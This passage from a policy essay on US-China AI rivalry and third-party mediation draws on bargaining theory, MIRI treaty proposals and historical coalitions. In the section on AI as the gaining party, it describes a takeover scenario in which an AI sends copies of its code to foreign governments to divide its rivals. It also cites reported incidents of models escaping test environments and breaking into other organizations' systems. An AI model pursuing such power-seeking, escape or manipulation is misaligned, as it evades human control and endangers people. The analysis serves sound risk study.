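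### If the agreement leaves the third party out

The United States and China might reach an agreement that makes the world safer but leaves the third party worse off. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe one possible bargain, in which each country promises to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence. Both could gain by signing, because a country should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. They would have to sign before either has superintelligence, because the winner would no longer have a reason to share. The bargain does not require them to leave anything for anyone else.

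García Herrero sees a milder version taking shape, in which the two powers manage AI incidents between themselves while Europe regulates products it does not make. Other agreements could be harsher. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) allows sanctions and force against outsiders. According to MIRI's *Summary*, this could mean narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. In a separate post, MIRI argues that an agreement could work without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The two powers do not control all of these alone, so they could not easily leave out the main suppliers.

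Exclusion has little effect on the choice if mediation doesn't change the exclusion. With the original values, an agreement lowers the third party's expected loss from a catastrophe by 25. The third party would prefer no agreement only if it lost more than 25 from being left out.

The effect is larger if mediating gets the third party a place in the agreement. Suppose being left out of an agreement would make it worse off by 10, and mediating would guarantee it a place. Even without mediation, there is a 10 percent chance of agreement, so the place is worth 1 on average. That is more than the 0.9 the third party expects from exploiting, so mediating would be better even if it made an agreement no more likely.

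But mediators often don't get a seat. The eight neutral countries in the test-ban talks didn't get one, so a third party may have to make a seat a condition of its help.

### If AI is the party that gains

Rendall and colleagues end with the possibility that AI itself wins the race. In Simmel's terms, the United States and China would be the two rivals and an uncontrolled AI the rejoicing third. Each power would keep the other from slowing down, and the AI would get more computing power and fewer restrictions than either would have allowed it without a rival. The AI could benefit without having caused the rivalry or being hostile to people. Rendall and colleagues worry mainly that its goals would harm people as a side effect, for instance by using up resources they need.

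An AI is literally a third pole only if it has goals of its own and acts on them consistently. A faulty system that causes a disaster benefits nobody. There might also be many AI systems with different goals, and they could become rivals too.

An AI with such goals might also divide its opponents deliberately. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send copies of its code, with engineering instructions and a promise of help in dominating the world, to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain". A third pole that had fallen behind could be one of those governments. It might accept, thinking it was taking advantage of the superpowers' rivalry, and not realize that the AI was using its ambition to divide them all.

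There is no evidence that an AI has tried anything like this. The incidents of summer 2026 show that models can escape test environments and break into other organizations' systems, which such a plan would require, but they do not show a model playing one country against another. Researchers disagree about how likely AI is to seek power. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

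Simmel thought that when a third party gains from a quarrel, the other two naturally respond by uniting. MIRI's *The Coalition* lists rivals who united against a greater threat. The United States and Iran, for example, both fought the Islamic State in Iraq. MIRI argues that governments would make sacrifices for an agreement with a rival if they took superintelligence as seriously as that kind of enemy.

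In these cases, however, the enemy already had an army and was taking territory. There might be no clear warning that an AI could defeat both powers, and without one, each power might see the AI as a weapon against the other. A third country could help by investigating incidents in both powers' AI systems and publishing its findings, since each power is likely to dismiss a warning from its rival as a trick to slow it down.

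Another of MIRI's examples shows why rivals may hesitate even when they agree about the threat. In the 1930s China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. They still distrusted each other, and in January 1941 Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army that was supposed to be on their side. The Communist Party grew from about 40,000 members when full-scale war with Japan began in 1937 to more than a million when it ended in 1945. The civil war resumed the next year, and by the end of 1949 the Communists had driven the Nationalists from the mainland.
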